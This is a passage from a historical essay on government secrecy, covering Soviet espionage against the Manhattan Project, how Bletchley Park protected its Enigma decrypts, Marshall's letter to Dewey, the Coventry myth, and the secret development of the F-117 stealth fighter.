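| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | Description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium |
| By April 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | The electromagnetic method of separating uranium |
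| September 1945 | David Greenglass | The explosive lenses and the initiator of the implosion bomb |
| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | Very detailed information on the implosion bomb |

Most of these dates are Ord's. The April 1945 entry comes from a decrypted Soviet cable of April 10 that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes. The National Counterintelligence Center dates Fuchs's first delivery to June 1945, but the cable shows that this is too late.

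A committee of British physicists concluded in the MAUD report of July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Cairncross, who later worked at Bletchley Park, was then private secretary to a minister with access to secret war files. Holloway notes that the report reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month Bush briefed Roosevelt on it. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would direct the Soviet bomb project, did not see it until the autumn of 1942. He thought it was clearly written by good physicists and made a bomb look much more feasible than he had believed.

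Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos, and both described *implosion* to the Soviets, the method in which explosives squeeze a bomb's plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, joined the British program in 1941 and came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944. The laboratory's own account, *Spies*, records that he gave sketches of the bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. Hall was an American physicist who, at 19, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. He said at the time that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. The two men were more useful to Moscow because neither knew about the other's spying, so it could compare their accounts and rule out an American deception.

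Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied drawings and parts from the workshop. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, adds a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

American counterintelligence did catch spies elsewhere. In early 1943 the FBI and Army agents discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into jobs where it could watch them. In Chicago the FBI and the Army identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey as a spy. His Soviet handler was living in the country illegally. Klehr and Haynes recount in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that Hiskey was never tried for spying. A trial would have meant discussing the project in open court.

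These successes misled the people who achieved them. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the *Manhattan District History* that praises agents for posing as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and concludes that quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood dates the page to 1944. It may be slightly later, since Groves commissioned the history only late that year, but either way Hall had probably already handed over his description of the bomb. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's officers opened mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos.

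One reason was that Groves put speed first. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have connections with the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer regardless of the information they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was right about Oppenheimer, but the decision shows how much risk he would accept to get a talented physicist. The FBI and Army intelligence also distrusted each other. After the war, Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people.

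### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on August 29, 1949. Ord writes that spying is commonly estimated to have saved one to two years. He notes that the historian Richard Rhodes puts the figure at two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Holloway has estimated that without intelligence the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did.

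The information on plutonium was especially valuable because the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. Its ore was adequate for making plutonium in a reactor, but separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Copying a tested design also mattered to Soviet scientists who had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

The case for a smaller effect starts with Soviet scientists' distrust of the stolen material, all of which they checked. The historian Michael Gordin therefore doubts that it saved any time, though he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein adds that Soviet scientists independently redid the work, and that the spies helped less with the hardest part of building a bomb, which is producing the uranium or plutonium. A RAND Corporation study, reported by TIME, also concluded from Soviet physicists'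 published papers that in 1939 and 1940 they were as advanced as those of any other country.

The Soviet government also made little use of what it had learned during the war. Kurchatov complained to Beria that work on uranium was still "completely unsatisfactory" despite improvements in 1943 and 1944. In May 1945 the request for more staff at Kurchatov's laboratory was for only about 400 people. Stalin ordered a crash program after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, some 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Ore could matter as much as secrets. In 1945 a Soviet team in Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov said this brought his first experimental reactor forward by a year.

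Stolen information could also mislead. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs's material on the hydrogen bomb did not lead to a workable design, and that Soviet scientists pursued that early American approach in vain until 1954. He also describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved credit for the first Soviet bomb, so witnesses on both sides have reputations to defend.

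Spying plausibly saved the Soviet program a year or two, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But it saved most of that time after August 1945, when the American government had shown the world that a bomb worked and Stalin had decided to fund one.

### Who knew by August 1945

Early in 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had found no Axis espionage against it. That is weak evidence that Germany didn't know the secret, because the same security service was about to miss several Soviet spies. The reaction of German physicists is much stronger evidence. After the war the British held a group of them, including Werner Heisenberg, at a country house called Farm Hall, where hidden microphones recorded them as they heard about Hiroshima on the BBC. Heisenberg refused to believe that it was an atomic bomb until a second bulletin three hours later. German officials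 had considered the possibility of an American bomb. Heisenberg later said that worry about one had changed his government's attitude to nuclear physics, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. But the officials did little spying to find out, and nobody in Germany seems to have drawn Flerov's conclusion with his confidence.

On March 10, 1945, a Japanese balloon, one of many that carried bombs across the Pacific, struck a power line in the American Northwest and briefly shut down the Manhattan Project's reactors at Hanford. The balloon hit the line by chance, and there is no sign that anyone in Japan knew what the reactors were.

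The Soviet Union knew about the project almost from the start. Soviet officials openly asked for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium, under Lend-Lease, the program that supplied America's allies with war goods. The Roosevelt administration granted the request but deliberately sent impure uranium.

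## How Bletchley Park used decrypts without revealing their source

The Manhattan Project had no weapon to use until the summer of 1945, so until then its leaders had to hide only the work of making one. But the British used Bletchley Park's decrypts from 1940 onward, often where the Germans could see the results. If German officers noticed that British convoys kept turning away just before they reached a line of submarines, they might guess that their ciphers had been broken and change them. The British therefore had to hide both the codebreaking and some of the advantage it gave them.

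### What the codebreakers could read

When an Enigma operator typed a letter, current ran through a set of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit up a different letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, so typing the same letter again usually gave a different result. Military versions also had a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. A receiving operator with the same settings could reverse the process. *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* explains that anyone could buy the early commercial model, so its security depended on the vast number of ways to set it up. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of why the Germans kept trusting the machine, the manufacturer boasted of more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter.

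Polish mathematicians broke the German army's Enigma in 1932. They worked out the rotor wiring from intercepted messages, with help from documents from a German spy, and built copies of the machine. In July 1939, about five weeks before Germany invaded, they showed British and French codebreakers their methods and gave them models of the machine.

German units changed their Enigma settings every day, so the codebreakers used Turing's Bombe to search for the new ones. Analysts first guessed a stretch of the original text, called a crib, such as the opening of a routine weather report. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could slide the crib along the enciphered message and discard any alignment where a letter lined up with itself. The Bombe then ran through the possible rotor positions and rejected those that led to a contradiction, such as one letter plugged to two others. Staff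 checked the few remaining positions by hand.

Ratcliff reports that in mid-November 1944 Bletchley Park was breaking 77 percent of German air force traffic but only 18 percent of army traffic. The German navy used its cipher machines more carefully, and the codebreakers did not read its main cipher regularly until 1941.

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, using a different cipher machine, made by the Lorenz company. The mathematician William Tutte worked out the machine's structure without seeing it. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, then built Colossus, an electronic machine that compared a message on punched tape with the patterns of the cipher wheels at 5,000 characters a second. The first Colossus was running at Bletchley Park in early 1944.

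### Rules for using the intelligence

The British let few people read the decrypts. Churchill received his in locked boxes, and the International Churchill Society (2013) notes that only he had the key. When he visited Bletchley Park on September 6, 1941, his principal private secretary rode with him but did not go inside, and did not know what the people there did.

The US Navy was even stricter. Kenneth Knowles, who tracked German submarines for its headquarters, described the arrangements at a 1977 symposium published as *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles). Only Knowles, a deputy and an enlisted man who kept the files handled Ultra at headquarters. Perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew it existed, but the commanders at sea who carried out orders based on it did not.

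Armies in the field needed the intelligence too, but the enemy could have discovered the secret by capturing a headquarters that held decrypts. F. W. Winterbotham, an air force officer in Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, organized Special Liaison Units, small teams stationed with the major headquarters. They received the messages, showed them to the few officers authorized to read them and took the paper back. *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower, March 15, 1944* (Marshall, 1944) set the terms on which American field commands would get Ultra. The released copy has a few redacted lines.

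The British also disguised the source. Reports often credited the information to "Boniface", an imaginary secret agent in German command offices, so that uncleared readers would think it came from a spy. Ratcliff adds that commanders could act on Ultra only if they had a second source to serve as a cover story, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a direction-finding fix, which locates a radio transmitter by where the bearings from several listening stations cross. The Germans knew that the Allies used direction finding, which made it a very good cover. In North Africa and the Atlantic, the Allies often sent an aircraft to "discover" a supply ship or submarine before they attacked it.

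Using decrypts for defense was less likely to expose their source than using them to attack. When the Admiralty steered a convoy around a line of German submarines (U-boats), their captains saw only empty sea, as they usually did. Sinking a supply submarine at a secret meeting point was much more suspicious. Knowles admitted that he and his superiors once skated on "pretty thin ice" by ordering an attack on a refueling group in the South Atlantic with only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial bearing as cover. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signaled back, "Too true to be good." The commander of a surviving U-boat questioned the security of German communications, but his superiors trusted their cipher.

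The cover also failed by accident. At the end of March 1944, German codebreakers read an American estimate of U-boat positions that came from decrypts. U-boat headquarters asked the captain of U-843 for his position and whether the enemy had seen him. His reply showed that the estimate had been very accurate, and he knew of no Allied sighting that explained it. But he had sent a radio message a few days earlier, and the U.S. Navy's wartime study *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* concluded that the Germans could not rule out direction finding.

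### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

The Germans had good evidence almost from the beginning that their cipher had been broken. *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret NSA study by Meyer, describes what German investigators found after the conquest of Poland in 1939. Captured Polish papers contained decrypted German messages, and the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually large salaries. But the Polish officers they questioned were too senior to explain the method, and the young mathematicians who understood it had escaped or were never questioned. Polish compartmentalization probably saved the secret. The investigators decided that one procedure for starting a message was weak, changed it in 1940, increased the number of plugboard connections from six to ten, and stopped worrying about the cipher's security.

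*The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) reports that the German navy reviewed its ciphers that month and found no problems. In August 1943, German military intelligence forwarded a warning from an agent in the US Navy Department, whom it considered its best in Washington, that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The naval staff's war diary called this "very improbable" but recorded that a new check was under way. That month, the navy also noticed that Allied forces had turned up at all its meetings at sea between August 3 and 11.

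The most serious alarm came in March 1944. Allied ships had sunk two German supply ships in the remote Indian Ocean within about a month, and a U-boat captain who watched the second one go down reported that supply meetings were "presumably" compromised. Within 48 hours the German navy began sending emergency settings based on the names of crew members, which only the intended captains would know. This would have defeated an enemy who had captured a list of settings, but it did not stop the codebreakers. An exhaustive investigation concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction finding and analysis alone.

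German cryptographers believed that trying enough combinations to find a setting would take too long to be useful. When something went wrong, they looked for a stolen key list, a traitor or a better radar. Each of these existed, so investigators always had a plausible explanation other than the machine. Meyer also suggests that experienced cryptographers did not want to believe that a handful of young Poles had done what they thought impossible.

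Secrecy inside the German government hampered the inquiries. The navy's cipher staff apparently never learned what the army had found in Poland, and the armed forces' cipher office did not see the warning from Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted information to people who needed it. As a result, nobody had all the evidence, and the German forces were less able to discover that they had a leak. Similar compartmentalization had kept Polish prisoners from revealing how the leak worked.

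Ratcliff describes a stubborn German belief in Enigma that survived considerable evidence against it, but Meyer points out that from 1943 German forces acted as if they suspected a large Allied codebreaking effort. They banned many secret messages from Enigma, moved traffic to cables and spread it over more keys. In 1944 a young naval lieutenant named Frowein showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to break the key, and he was decorated for it. The navy ordered new rotors, but too late to matter. The evidence suggests that few of the many Germans who suspected Enigma suspected the right weakness. Meyer adds that an improved rotor was ready for production in February 1943, but officials delayed it because they still considered Enigma secure.

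Meyer also concludes that the Allies' success does not prove their secrecy rules worked. The Germans learned important facts about the codebreaking, and it survived anyway, "hanging by a very slender thread". Several improvements could have ended it if the Germans had introduced them fully and used them correctly.

### The ten months without U-boat traffic

At the start of February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a separate key, called Triton, and an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. It made the change because of growing radio traffic and general worries about security, without knowing that the Allies were reading Enigma. As a result, Bletchley Park could not read the U-boats' messages again until December.

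The German historian Jürgen Rohwer, who spoke at the same symposium as Knowles, calculated how many convoys the U-boats found on the North Atlantic routes.

| Period | State of Allied codebreaking | Share of convoys the U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Current reading | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Reading with short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | Triton unread until December | 34% |
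| January 1943 | Often current | 20% |

The comparison is fairly good evidence of Ultra's value, because the average number of U-boats on these routes in late 1942 was only slightly higher than in late 1941. It was higher still in January 1943, about 40 against 24, yet the U-boats found fewer convoys. However, German codebreakers had also become better at reading Allied convoy orders, and escort ships had gained equipment for locating U-boat radios. Losing Ultra mattered less in early 1942, when the U-boats hunted individually off the Americas and used their radios less.

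The Allies recovered partly by luck, when British sailors took cipher documents from U-559 as it sank in the Mediterranean in October 1942. Bletchley Park used the documents to break Triton.

British officials made a mistake much like the German one. Through 1942 and early 1943 the German navy's codebreakers were reading the cipher that Allied navies used for convoys. Patrick Beesly, who had worked in the Admiralty's submarine tracking room, called the situation "rather ridiculous", since each side was reading the other's messages without knowing the other was doing the same. The Allies confirmed their suspicions when they decrypted a German signal that mentioned results from German codebreaking, the kind of slip that the rules for Ultra were meant to prevent. A companion study, the U.S. Navy's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, dates the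 proof to May 1943 and the replacement cipher to June 10.

### Who decided

Churchill and the chiefs of staff headed the system, and Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, controlled Bletchley Park and sent Churchill boxes of decrypts. The Admiralty made the day-to-day decisions about the sea war, and it could decide badly even with good intelligence. In July 1942 intelligence officers correctly judged that the battleship *Tirpitz* had not left port to attack the Arctic convoy PQ 17. Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, did not believe them and ordered the convoy to scatter, which left its ships without protection from U-boats and aircraft.

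The codebreakers had little say over how others used their work, and in 1941 they struggled even to get typists. Officials in London ignored their requests. On October 21, 1941, Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry bypassed their superiors with their *Letter to Winston Churchill* (1941). They wrote that they were acting entirely on their own initiative and complained that it was hard to make the responsible authorities understand how important the work was. Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself.

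In a note marked "Action this day", Churchill told his chief military assistant, General Ismay, "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority." According to a follow-up note that survives with Turing's letter, Menzies was satisfied by November 18 that officials were doing everything possible, although not all the new staff had arrived.

The letter shows how secrecy can disrupt an organization's ordinary channels, though it is usually told as a story about Churchill's energy. Officials who did not know what Bletchley Park produced had no reason to give it typists ahead of anyone else. The codebreakers could not tell them why it needed priority, or take the problem to a member of Parliament or a newspaper. They succeeded because Churchill knew the secret, had visited a few weeks earlier, and was willing to read a letter from people far below him.

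### Which allies learned the secret

Britain began sharing codebreaking information with the United States before the Americans entered the war. American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park early in 1941 and learned about some of its work. An agreement on naval codebreaking followed in October 1942. In May 1943 the British codebreaking agency and the US War Department agreed that the Americans would lead on Japanese military ciphers and the British on German and Italian ones. They also agreed to exchange results and follow the same security rules. An ally that received Ultra had to accept British rules for protecting it.

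Britain did not tell the Soviet Union that it was reading Enigma. Churchill passed some warnings to Stalin but disguised their source. Cairncross, the Bletchley Park translator who had earlier passed atomic papers to Moscow, supplied decrypts directly, including material on German forces before the battle of Kursk in 1943. Soviet leaders could therefore check the disguised official warnings against the stolen decrypts.

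Marian Rejewski and Henryk Zygalski, two of the Polish mathematicians who had begun the work on Enigma, reached Britain in 1943. The British set them to work on minor German ciphers and did not admit them to Bletchley Park or tell them what it had achieved.

### Marshall's letter to Thomas Dewey

The 1944 American presidential election put the secrecy of Allied codebreaking at risk. Republicans were accusing the Roosevelt administration of failing to prevent the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Before the attack, American codebreakers had built a machine that deciphered Japanese diplomatic messages, and in 1944 Japan was still using some of the same ciphers. General Marshall heard that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, knew about the codebreaking and might use it in his campaign.

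Marshall wrote to Dewey on September 25, and Colonel Carter Clarke delivered the letter by hand. In the letter, which the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, later released, Marshall first asked Dewey either to promise not to tell anyone what followed or to stop reading. Dewey stopped reading. According to HistoryNet, he had noticed the word "cryptograph", worried that a promise would keep him from talking about things he already knew, and was "confident that Franklin Roosevelt is behind this whole thing".

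Two days later Marshall tried again on easier terms. Dewey would have to keep secret only what he did not already know and did not later learn from someone else. In the second letter, which the NSA has also released, Marshall gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor the Secretary of War knew he was writing. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, had agreed to the letter, and the only others who knew of it were seven security officers and a secretary.

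Marshall told Dewey that decrypts had put American ships in the right place at the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway, and that the main source on Hitler's intentions was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations in a cipher that the Americans could read. To show how easily a source could disappear, he described how American agents had secretly searched Japanese offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code around the world, and more than a year later the Americans had still not broken the new one.

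Dewey kept silent and lost the election. The military case for silence was strong, since the codes were still in use and the decrypts were helping men in combat. But silence also helped Roosevelt, because voters did not hear that his government had been reading Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor. Marshall wrote that none of those messages had mentioned Hawaii until one that reached his staff the day after the attack, but voters had no chance to weigh either the accusation or that defense.

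Marshall took the unusual step of protecting the secret by telling Thomas Dewey, a potential critic, more of it, so that he would understand the harm exposure would do. By contrast, when Representative Engel threatened to expose the Manhattan Project, officials satisfied him with figures about roads and housing. Marshall did not ask the president first, though by late October he had told Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, about the matter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey*.

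### Why the silence lasted until the 1970s

The congressional committee investigating Pearl Harbor released Marshall's letter in December 1945, according to a contemporary newspaper in Papers Past. American magazines then described the machine that had read Japanese messages, and the public learned its code name, Magic. In the published letter, Marshall also wrote that the Americans had German codes as well as Japanese ones, and he referred to the British government's "most secret sources". Yet for almost thirty years, hardly anyone asked which German codes he meant.

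The British had a practical reason to say nothing after the war, because other countries went on using Enigma or similar machines. Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025) recounts that American codebreakers worked on East German Enigma messages until 1956. This explains the first decade of silence better than the second, when the remaining reasons were more general. The codebreaking agencies did not want other governments to think about the weaknesses of cipher machines, and thousands of former staff had promised never to speak.

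The secret began to come out in other countries. A Polish book reported in 1967 that young Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma. Ratcliff writes that former German officers dismissed this as "wishful thinking", and historians did not follow it up. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had once run the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, because they would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. Gustave Bertrand, the French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, published his own account in 1973.

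Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* appeared in 1974 and reached a far larger audience. The American historian Harold Deutsch wrote a few years later that it produced "the most sweeping sensation thus far created by an historical revelation". In *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, he was also astonished at how little historians had speculated about codebreaking before then. Colossus stayed secret a little longer. The British government released photographs of it in 1975, and the computer scientist Brian Randell published the first substantial account in 1976.

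### Testing the Coventry story

Winterbotham wrote from memory, and one of his stories became the most famous part of the book. On the night of November 14, 1940, German bombers destroyed much of Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands, and killed 507 civilians. Winterbotham said that the city's name appeared in a decrypt at about three that afternoon, and that he telephoned it to one of Churchill's private secretaries. *Myth* (McIver 2002) traces the claim to Winterbotham and two other authors of the period, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. In the strongest version of the story, Churchill knew for days and let the city burn to protect Ultra.

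The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* (1940) reproduces part of the Air Ministry's surviving file from that week. On November 11 officials learned that a captured German airman had told his cellmate about a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham planned for November 15 to 20. The same day another source revealed German plans for a huge raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. Within a day Air Intelligence knew which air fleets would take part and that there were three alternative target areas. The Air Staff issued orders for a counter-plan, Cold Water, at 3 a.m. on November 14.

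Churchill's official biographer, Martin Gilbert (2008), found that the intelligence report of November 12 listed five possible targets, all in or around London or on the coasts of Kent and Essex. Analysts at Bletchley Park doubted the prisoner's story because it was older than their other information. On November 14 Churchill read a summary that put the target "probably in the vicinity of London", with the caveat that later information might point to Coventry or Birmingham. That afternoon he was leaving for the country when he opened a new message from Menzies, and he told his driver to turn back because he expected London to be attacked. He sent his two duty secretaries to a shelter and waited impatiently on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that never came.

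One of those secretaries, John Colville, wrote in his diary that day that the Air Ministry found the exact destination "difficult to determine". The British learned the target when the Germans switched on the radio beams that guided their aircraft. They then ordered fighters to patrol over Coventry and fire engines to come from the surrounding towns. Churchill had ordered more anti-aircraft guns for the city the week before, after a minister complained about its defenses.

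The evidence that nobody sacrificed Coventry is strong. It includes a diary entry written on the day and official papers that nobody expected the public to see, while the claim that the city was sacrificed relies on one man's memory after 34 years. Ghost Bombers, a website whose study of the raid draws on Bletchley Park's own papers, also concludes that Ultra gave no clear warning of the date or the target. The story does have a small basis in fact, because a prisoner had named Coventry in advance. Analysts wrongly discounted what he said, which was an ordinary mistake in weighing conflicting reports.

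Readers found the story easy to believe because the rules for Ultra did lead commanders to hold back from some attacks when they had no cover story. Churchill's defenders could not easily answer the charge in 1974, since the public had few records to check it against.

### What the secrecy cost

For three decades, historians explained the war in Europe without considering decrypts, one of its most important sources of information, and credited radar, generalship and luck for results that had also depended on them. Then some writers overcorrected. Beesly complained in 1977 that popular books made it seem as if the Allies had known every German move since 1940 and hardly needed ships or aircraft. He thought the Allies would still have won the Atlantic without Ultra, but later and at much greater cost. Rohwer ranked Ultra first among the causes of the Allied success there in the spring of 1943.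 Both men had to reconstruct Ultra's role more than thirty years afterward, when many of the people who could have explained the decisions were dead.

Secrecy also kept Flowers from getting public credit for Colossus. When the US Army showed the public its electronic computer ENIAC in February 1946, people took it to be the first large electronic calculating machine, although Colossus had been running for two years. ENIAC could handle a much wider range of problems than Colossus, which was built for a single job, so Colossus does not simply replace ENIAC in the history of computing. But Flowers, who burned his drawings on official orders, could not point out that he had already made some 1,600 electronic valves work together reliably, which many engineers had thought impossible.

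Some of the knowledge survived in people's memories. Turing and Max Newman, the mathematician whose section had used Colossus, both worked on computers at Manchester after the war but could not say where they had learned what electronics could do. Turing died in 1954, twenty years before the public heard what he had done at Bletchley Park. The British government did not release the codebreakers' technical report on the Lorenz cipher until 2000, two years after Flowers's death.

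## How stealth aircraft were developed in secret in peacetime

American engineers developed stealth aircraft in commercial factories, while trade magazines wrote about their work and Congress could normally call weapons program managers to testify. The Air Force still kept a working squadron officially secret for five years.

### What the radar equation demands

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and listens for the echo. The pulse spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches an aircraft falls with the square of its distance, R. The echo spreads in the same way on the return trip, which divides it by R² again. The power that gets back to the radar is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the aircraft's radar cross section. Since the radar needs some minimum echo to notice anything, its maximum range is

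R = (k × σ)^¼

where k stands for the radar's own qualities, such as its power, antenna and sensitivity. Because of the fourth root, modest reductions in cross section achieve very little. The table shows what happens to a radar that can detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 miles.

| Cut in radar cross section | Range divided by | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 112 miles |
| 100-fold | 3.2 | 63 miles |
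| 1,000-fold | 5.6 | 36 miles |
| 10,000-fold | 10 | 20 miles |

Lockheed had already achieved some of the reductions in this table. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, its engineers cut the radar cross section of the high-altitude spy planes that led to the SR-71 by a factor of about 100, and a later drone achieved roughly another factor of 10. In 1974 the Pentagon wanted a 10,000-fold cut. Radar could still detect such an aircraft, but radars spaced so that their coverage overlaps at 200 miles leave wide gaps at 20, and defenders who detect an aircraft only at the last moment have too little time to shoot.

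### A theory from the Soviet Union

Engineers can reduce an aircraft's radar echo with materials that absorb radar waves or with a shape that deflects them away from the radar. Westwick explains that shape matters more. To choose a shape, designers needed to calculate its echo, but the existing theory worked for smooth surfaces and not for sharp edges, where a radar wave sets up extra electric currents that die away quickly with distance from the edge.

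The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for including those currents in 1962. The Soviet military neither classified it nor used it for aircraft. The US Air Force translated the work, more than 200 pages of mathematics, in 1971, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified stealth documents for the National Security Archive. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, recalled that the company mathematician Denys Overholser brought him the paper. Rich called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology".

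Lockheed's engineers had a computer program, Echo 1, that predicted the radar return of a given shape. It could calculate in only two dimensions, so they designed an aircraft made of flat panels and called the first version the Hopeless Diamond. When Lockheed's Ben Rich showed a seven-foot model to a visiting officer at a radar range, the screen stayed blank until a crow landed on the model.

Besides Ufimtsev's theory, the Americans had their own measurements of how radar waves scatter, computers fast enough to apply the equations to a whole aircraft, and electronic flight controls that could keep an unstable aircraft flying. The government did not classify the radar theory or the early research on flight controls. It did classify some of the other work, but the most important secret was that the combination worked.

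### From Have Blue to the F-117

Secrecy nearly kept Lockheed, the eventual winner, out of the competition. In 1974, DARPA asked five aircraft companies to study stealth aircraft but did not invite Lockheed, because it did not know about the company's spy-plane work for the CIA. Lockheed could not mention that work until Kelly Johnson, the founder of its Skunk Works, got a letter from the CIA allowing him to disclose limited details. DARPA then let the company join on a $1 contract.

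The Pentagon offered $20 million for two test aircraft, and Rich needed $10 million more from Lockheed, which was recovering from heavy losses on its L-1011 airliner. The board agreed in 1976. Have Blue's designers put low radar visibility ahead of aerodynamics. The aircraft first flew in December 1977, 20 months after the contract, although Johnson had told Rich it never would. Scofield, a retired Air Force general, reports that the two aircraft made 36 and 52 flights over 18 months and met the program's test objectives, though mechanical problems destroyed both.

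Lockheed received the contract for the F-117 on November 16, 1978. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) dates the first flight to June 18, 1981, and the start of operational service to October 26, 1983, when the unit had ten aircraft. Lockheed saved time by using parts from other aircraft, including engines from the Navy's F/A-18, a navigation system from the B-52 bomber and brakes from a business jet. The whole program cost $6.56 billion, including nearly $2 billion for development and $295 million for construction. The 59 aircraft cost well under half of that total.

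Secrecy also shaped how the engineers worked. DARPA and the Air Force kept Lockheed's stealth team strictly apart from its rival at Northrop, but Westwick describes one exception. Lockheed had proposed a flying wing, an aircraft with no separate fuselage, for another project, and DARPA managers liked the idea enough to drop hints about it to Northrop. Northrop eventually used it for the B-2 bomber. Complete separation would have kept this useful idea from Northrop.

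### Hiding a squadron at Tonopah

A squadron is harder to hide than a laboratory because its aircraft have to fly. The Air Force based the F-117s at Tonopah, a remote and largely abandoned airfield in Nevada. *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993) describes how the Air Force hid them.

In the fall of 1980, Major Al Whitley, an instructor at Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas, reported to a room in the officers' quarters. A colonel checked his identity card and asked whether he would postpone staff college to fly the A-7, an old attack aircraft that the Air Force was retiring. Whitley had to answer before he left the room, without consulting his wife. The Air Force told him and the other recruits that they would test electronics for the A-7. It revealed the real mission to them one at a time, when a superior judged each man ready. Whitley waited a few months to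 learn it. At Nellis, the only outsider who knew the real mission was the general in charge of the Fighter Weapons Center.

The A-7s' cockpits resembled the one planned for the F-117, so pilots could train in them. The planes also gave the unit a plausible reason to exist.

At Tonopah the F-117s flew only at night, and in the early years work often began an hour after sunset. Cargo planes delivered new aircraft from California after dark. About 2,500 people eventually worked there. Chartered airliners flew them in from Nellis on Monday mornings and back on Fridays, and they were not allowed to say where they had been. Pilots who left the program signed what amounted to a promise to forget it. Many people at Nellis knew what the airliners were for but didn't talk about it.

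The first serious leaks came after an F-117 crashed at night near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986, killing its pilot. The government declared the site a national security area, and the Air Force refused to say what had crashed. Soon afterward the *Washington Post* quoted unnamed defense sources who said that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the true number, and within days the *Sacramento Bee* described the base at Tonopah. Another F-117 crashed in October 1987. When an A-7 also crashed, reporters found that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed at Bakersfield. The A-7s were meant as cover for the stealth program, but no other active-duty unit still flew them, so outside experts guessed that the stealth pilots used them for daytime practice.

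Pilot disorientation was the main cause of both F-117 crashes, and the cockpit layout contributed to it. The rule against daytime flying may have made it worse. The wing's commander later said that a new pilot's first flight in a single-seat aircraft was much easier if he could see outside.

The secrecy also hindered the Americans who needed to understand stealth. By 1984 the CIA needed 25 more clearances before its analysts could study how stealth aircraft would fare against Soviet defenses. In August 1985 the intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviet Union might respond. According to Richelson, it included a speculative drawing of a stealth fighter, taken from the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, that looked little like the real aircraft.

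### What Congress learned, and the law that followed

The eight members of Congress who knew about stealth sat on the main defense committees, and the Pentagon relied on them to persuade their colleagues that the hidden money was well spent. Until the mid-1980s, other members could not question the budget or call the program's managers to testify. Without a war, members had less reason to accept the secrecy than their predecessors in 1944, and the rising cost of the B-2 gave them a reason to object.

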